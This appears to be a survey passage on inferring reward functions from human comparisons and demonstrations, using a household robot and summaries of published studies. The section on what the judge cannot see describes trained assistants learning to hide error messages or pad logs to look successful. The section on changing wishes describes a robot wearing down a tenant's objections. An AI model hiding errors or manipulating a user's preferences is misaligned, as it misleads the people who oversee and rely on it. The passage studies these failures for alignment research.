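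Jin and colleagues also tested whether the private notes were useful for training. They had a small model rewrite disappointing answers, then trained it to prefer the new versions. On a general instruction-following test, the model won 48.1% of comparisons when the notes guided the rewriting and 43.6% when follow-up messages did. Some of the gain may come from having more examples, because the notes had identified more than twice as many disappointing answers as the messages had. Few users would annotate every conversation, but an operator could ask a small sample of volunteers to do so and use their notes to check how well its system interprets everyone else's messages.

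## What logs and comparisons leave undetermined

Even if a tenant answers every question honestly and carefully, her answers can fit several reward functions that call for different behaviour. More answers of the same kind may not distinguish between these functions. The operator may need to ask a different kind of question, collect new recordings, or go back and talk to her.

### Rewards that fit the same answers

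Suppose the robot can bring a mug by a direct route of five steps or a roundabout one of ten, and the trip ends when it arrives. If each step earns a reward of 1 on the direct route and 0.4 on the roundabout route, the direct route is better, with a total of 5 against 4, ignoring discounting. Adding 1 to the reward for every step raises the totals to 10 and 14, so the robot should then take the roundabout route.

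Comparisons of equally long clips can't show which version is right. In the first version, five steps of the direct route score 5 and five steps of the other route score 2. In the second, they score 10 and 7. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference, which is 3 in both versions, so either way it predicts that the tenant will choose the direct route 95% of the time.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe a task in which an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. A reward of +1 per step fits the same comparisons, but an agent that maximises it will avoid the goal forever. In their grid worlds, where a run ended at the goal, learning from comparisons failed badly until they added a workaround. Adding a constant to the reward for every step is harmless if all runs are equally long, and they suspect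 this partly explains why researchers so often fix the length.

A household robot's trips vary in length, but asking the tenant to compare the two whole trips can distinguish the two versions. The first version predicts that she will choose the direct trip 73% of the time, and the second predicts 2%.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions remain possible after unlimited data. If a person's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model and she compares clips of every length, including a single step against an empty clip, her answers determine the reward for every step that can occur. If she compares only whole runs from the start, more than one reward function can still fit her answers, but the same policies are best under all of them in that environment.

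These results hold only if the judge is slightly inconsistent. Knox and colleagues give the example of a gamble with equal chances of a win and a loss, where the loss is worth −10 and the safe alternative is worth 0. The agent should take the gamble if a win is worth 11, which makes the average 0.5, but not if a win is worth 9, which makes it −0.5. In both cases a perfectly consistent judge prefers the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss, so her answers don't show whether the agent should gamble. If she sometimes makes mistakes, their frequency shows how much more she values one result than another, but only if the mistakes follow the assumed formula. It seems safer to ask her directly whether she would accept a coin toss between two of the results in place of the third. Skalse and colleagues show that choices between such lotteries determine the reward up to its scale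 and other changes that don't affect the best policy.

Demonstrations leave a different gap, because they don't show how an action's average reward divides among its possible results. Suppose that when the tenant steers the robot to put a mug on a shelf, the mug stays upright nine times in ten. The robot can infer from her steering that the average reward is, say, 9, but an upright mug could be worth 10 and a fallen one 0, or both could be worth 9. The difference doesn't matter in her flat, but on a wobbly shelf where half the mugs fall, the average would be 5 in the first case and 9 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that this gap can leave the inferred reward almost unconstrained wherever a new environment behaves differently from the old one. The tenant could close the gap by comparing a fallen mug with an upright one, but not by giving more demonstrations on the same shelf.

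### Wants and mistakes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a poker game in which Alice holds a full house and calls Bob's bet. Only four tens would beat her, which is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Perhaps she wants his money and is relying on the odds, or perhaps she wants to flatter him by losing and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. Both explanations fit her call, even though the rewards they assign her are exactly opposite.

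More generally, a person's behaviour depends on what she wants, her reward, and on how she turns her wants into actions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call her planner. They prove that any behaviour fits any reward if the planner is strange enough. The tenant might want nothing and move the way she does anyway. She might want to do exactly what she is doing at every moment, or she might want the opposite and always choose the action that is worst by her own standards.

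The usual preference for the simplest explanation doesn't rule out such absurd theories. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, and the absurd ones add only a line or two to that. A realistic one has to add the details of her biases, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price she will pay for chocolate, and why it shifts the price of wine less. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that realistic explanations are therefore more complex, but they don't prove it, since nobody has a formal definition of a realistic explanation. They do show that reversing both the reward and the planner gives an explanation about as complex as the original.

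More recordings can't solve this problem, even if they come from many different kitchens. Comparisons alone can't solve it either, because choosing a clip is also behaviour. A tenant who hates broken mugs and answers correctly gives the same answers as one who loves broken mugs and always presses the wrong key. Live contact has the same limit, because it only adds more behaviour to interpret.

An assumption about how she errs does help. The noisily rational model assumes that she does better than chance, which rules out the tenant who always presses the wrong key. Reddy and colleagues' method for inferring false beliefs and *Supervised Reward Inference* both assume that somebody knows what people wanted in some earlier examples. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they include a judgment about what counts as a mistake. They point out that people often agree about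 each other's mistakes, so people must share some of these assumptions.

The theorem is less worrying for mugs and shelves, because hardly anyone would dispute that the tenant usually presses the key she means to. It matters more when people disagree about what the mistake is. If she says she wants to eat less sugar but keeps sending the robot for biscuits, either her statement or her requests could be the mistake.

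### Outcomes and decisions

The Bradley–Terry model of clips also assumes that people judge a clip by its total reward. Knox and colleagues give an example where this seems wrong. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

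Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, the rule that contrastive preference learning later adopted. If actions have predictable results, a clip's regret is

$$V(s_{\text{start}})-\left(R(\sigma)+V(s_{\text{end}})\right)$$

where $V$ is the best return available from a state and $R(\sigma)$ is the clip's total reward. Suppose the first car starts in a position worth 0 and ends in one worth −50. Its regret is $0-(0-50)=50$. The second starts in a position worth −1, loses 1 point in the scrape and ends in one worth 0, so its regret is 0. Total reward favours the first clip by 1 point, and regret favours the second by 50.

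To test the two rules, the researchers taught people a game in which a delivery van earns and loses money on a grid of roads, then asked them to compare short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they kept 1,812 answers from 50 people. Regret predicted the answers better than total reward did, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62, where a coin toss would score 0.69. But a loss of 0.57 is equivalent to giving each actual answer a 57% chance, so neither rule describes people well. Both rules led to nearly optimal policies when a few hundred answers were available, but regret did so more often with between about 18 and 90.

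The people in this study had just learned how the game worked and what everything cost. The regret model depends on the judge being able to recognise a good decision, which is harder for a tenant who doesn't know how fast the robot can stop. Contrastive preference learning had mixed results with human answers, which also suggests that no single rule fits everyone.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people judge by regret but the system assumes they judge by total reward. In the ideal case, the fitted score for each step is minus its regret, so the best action in every state scores 0 and the others score less. These scores pick the right actions in the flat where the tenant gave her answers, but they depend on the layout of that flat. If heading for the gap beside the sofa was the best move when she judged the clips, it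 will still score 0 after someone blocks the gap, whereas a reward for reaching the shelf would still be correct.

Collecting more answers only makes the system more confident in the wrong rule. An operator can instead fit both rules to some of the answers and check which better predicts the rest, without contacting the tenant. Knox and colleagues also suspect that people can judge by either standard, depending on their training and how the question is asked. The operator could therefore tell the tenant to judge either what happened in the clip or how well the robot acted.

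### Features that accompany success

A reward model can predict a person's answers from the wrong features. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons each. Software made the comparisons using the true reward. They then trained one policy on the fitted reward and another on the true reward.

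| Task | Unseen comparisons predicted correctly | Success with fitted reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly every recorded spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model could predict the answers from how far forward the spoon was, without learning that the spoon should stop at the mouth. The fitted reward was higher for moving the spoon behind the person's head than for feeding them. In the reaching task, fast arm movements were slightly more common in good recordings, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin.

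The fitted rewards scored these failures above the behaviour of the successful policies, so the policies failed because of the rewards, not because of how they were trained. More comparisons raised the success rate in feeding from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with the full set, but did little for the other two tasks. Accuracy was also a poor predictor of policy performance, since some reward models that correctly predicted 99.5% of validation comparisons led to worse policies than others that predicted 98.5%.

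A fitted reward can have a low average error on the log and still be disastrous, because the average weights each state by how often it appears in the log, while the policy determines how often the robot visits it. Suppose the reward is exactly right on 9,999 of 10,000 recorded steps and 20 points too high on the other. Its average error is 0.002. But if the robot can reach that state and stay there, the error adds 200 points to the value of staying at a discount factor of 0.9, which is probably more than the value of anything the tenant wants.

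Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, tested whether better questions help. In some of their tasks, an agent carries a glass of water across a grid to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In runs that go straight to the goal and stop there, calm water coincides with reaching the goal, so a reward model may learn to reward calm water. The agent can then score well by standing still anywhere.

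Their method, IMPEC, picks the run whose place in a ranking should reveal most about the reward, then queries the judge until it finds that place. In the simplest water task, its average return was 18.1, compared with 12.9 for ordinary preference learning. With a strip of lava in the way, the returns were 17.7 and 8.7. Choosing single pairs by information gain was less reliable, with returns of 7.3 without the lava and 13.3 with it. The differences came mostly from how many of the five training runs learned the wrong goal. Every method did badly on a task where the agent had to find a door, and Chen and colleagues call the statistical evidence for their method not particularly strong.

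Choosing the reward model's inputs well can help more than asking for more comparisons. Tien and colleagues greatly improved performance on the reaching task by removing inputs unrelated to the reward. For the itch task, they added an input that recorded whether a scratch had succeeded, and performance rose sharply. This approach requires someone to know in advance which inputs matter, and it didn't fix the feeding task, where the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the reward model needs.

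Both studies trained their policies in a simulator, where the policies could move far from the recorded behaviour. A pessimistic offline learner would be less likely to move the spoon behind the person's head if no recording showed that movement, but this protection ends when someone reuses the reward. McKinney, Duan and colleagues, in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found that learned rewards can fail when used to train a new policy from scratch, so a tenant's old reward may not be safe to use with a new robot and a different log. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* recommends stopping training before a policy fully maximises an imperfect reward, which limits the damage but doesn't correct the reward.

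Live interaction may not solve the problem. Tien and colleagues retrained a reward model for 50 rounds on comparisons that included the policy's latest behaviour, and the problem appeared to persist.

### What the judge cannot see

Suppose the robot can try to lift a stack of mugs onto the shelf. Half the time it succeeds, which is worth 6 points to the tenant, and half the time it breaks them, which is worth −10. The attempt is worth −2 on average, so the robot should leave the stack alone. But if the mugs fall behind the counter, the camera doesn't record them. The tenant sees an empty shelf in the clip and thinks there is only a 10% chance that something broke, so she values the clip at −1. Her answers make the attempt seem to be worth $0.5\times6-0.5\times1=2.5$.

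Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study this problem with a software assistant whose user sees only a log of its commands. The assistant can hide error messages. Training rewards it for hiding them if the user isn't suspicious enough of a log without errors, and for filling the log with details the user doesn't want to read if the user is too suspicious. Lang and colleagues prove that when such training settles on a policy that isn't truly the best, the policy makes its results look better than they are, does the task less well in order to make a good impression, or does both. The proof assumes that the situation fully determines what the user sees.

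If some of a recorded robot's accidents happen outside the camera's view, the reward model can learn to favour the actions that led to them, even if the robot wasn't trying to hide anything.

One remedy is to model what the judge believes when she sees a clip. Lang and colleagues tested this in four small cases, giving the learner a simulated person's exact beliefs and answer probabilities. The learner found the best policy in three cases, while ordinary training found it in none. They attributed one of the three successes to luck because, under their theory, the answers left the reward ambiguous in that case.

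This ambiguity can remain even with unlimited answers and a perfect model of the judge. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had turned off error messages, so the user's answers reveal only an average value for the two cases. Those answers are consistent with a reward that strongly favours hiding errors. No question about the kitchen clips can reveal how much the tenant minds mugs breaking behind the counter, because she never sees it happen. She needs clips that show that area, perhaps from a second camera. If the log came from one camera, the operator has to make new recordings, though a careful driver can steer the robot for them. Lang and colleagues also suggest combining many easily collected judgments of partial evidence with a few that take more effort, in which the judge sees everything.

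The mismatch can also go the other way, when the judge sees something that is missing from the reward model's inputs. In one version of the feeding task, Tien and colleagues removed the information about the food from those inputs, although the comparisons still depended on it. Success fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

### Accidents that nobody recorded

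If a serious accident happens once in 10,000 trips, a log of 1,000 trips has a 90% chance of containing none. Even if one of 1,000 clips shows an accident, 15 randomly chosen pairs of clips have a 3% chance of including it. The tenant may have strong feelings about what the robot should do if a toddler is on the stairs, but she can't express them by choosing between two clips of mugs.

The theorem on clips of every length doesn't help here, because it assumes that she sees everything that can happen. For situations that no clip shows, the fitted reward is whatever the network predicts from similar ones. Pessimism about unfamiliar actions is only a partial defence, because unfamiliar situations can also arise without the system causing them, such as when a toddler walks into the room.

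The system may also be unable to learn how bad a recorded accident was. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person comparing two clips that they value 10 points apart picks the worse one about once in 22,000 times. If the gap is 20 points, they do so about once in 500 million times. The tenant will therefore almost certainly reject the clip of the scald every time, whether a scald is worth −20 or −2,000, and the system can't infer which from the answers. But how slowly the robot should carry the kettle depends on that value.

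Losing the extremes can also hurt performance in less dramatic tasks. Yang and colleagues, who developed FB-PbRL, found that fitted rewards bunched in the middle of the range in the two walking tasks. Policies based on those rewards earned much less there than policies based on the true rewards.

Collecting more ordinary recordings is an inefficient way to learn about accidents, and live trials are the worst way, because someone has to get hurt first. The operator could stage a fall with a doll, borrow recordings from other homes, or generate clips with a model of the world, though a model trained on a log without accidents may predict accidents badly. To find out how bad a scald would be for the tenant, the operator could ask how many minutes she would wait to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of one. People may not answer such questions very reliably, but their answers at least contain information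 about the size of the harm. For some accidents, setting a firm limit would be more sensible than inferring a trade-off.

### Wishes that change or conflict

All the methods so far try to infer a single, fixed reward function. Suppose the robot always asks before throwing away old food, and asking is worth 0 to the tenant. If it stops asking, she is annoyed the first ten times (−5 each), but then gets used to it and enjoys the quiet (+1 each). Over 100 occasions, not asking is worth $-50+90=40$. A robot that adds up her reactions as they occur will therefore stop asking and wear down her objections. A robot that follows only her original wishes will keep asking, even if she has since changed her mind for her own reasons.

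*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formally models such cases, in which a person's reward function can change and the AI system can influence the change. It compares eight natural definitions of alignment and finds that each may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or be too risk-averse to be practical. No amount of data would determine which of the eight to use, because they differ on which of a person's wishes should count.

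If the tenant's wishes change on their own, the problem is easier to manage. Old answers still become misleading, and many of them can outweigh a few recent ones, but the operator can date the answers, give recent ones more weight and ask some questions again. The operator has to stay in contact with the tenant to do this, but the robot doesn't have to try anything new.

People can also answer the same question differently when nothing important has changed. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which trivial differences, such as the order of the questions, changed how people assessed their own values. In another study they cite, some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one side. A system that averages such answers gives earlier and later views equal weight, which someone who has since heard a good argument may not want.

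Conflicts between people are a further problem, even if the system knows who gave each answer. Suppose the tenant wants the robot to stay off the rug and her flatmate wants it to take the shortest route, which crosses the rug. Comparisons reveal each person's reward only in combination with $\beta$, which measures how consistently they answer. If both care equally but he answers a third as consistently, the fitted rewards for crossing might be −3 for her and +1 for him. These add up to −2, so the robot stays off the rug because he answered less consistently, even though he cares as much as she does.

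Asking each of them some questions twice would help estimate how consistent they are, but it wouldn't put their wishes on a common scale, since he might be more consistent simply because he cares more. Even a correct scale wouldn't settle whether the person who owns the rug should have more say. The two of them have to decide that, and the robot can then follow their decision.
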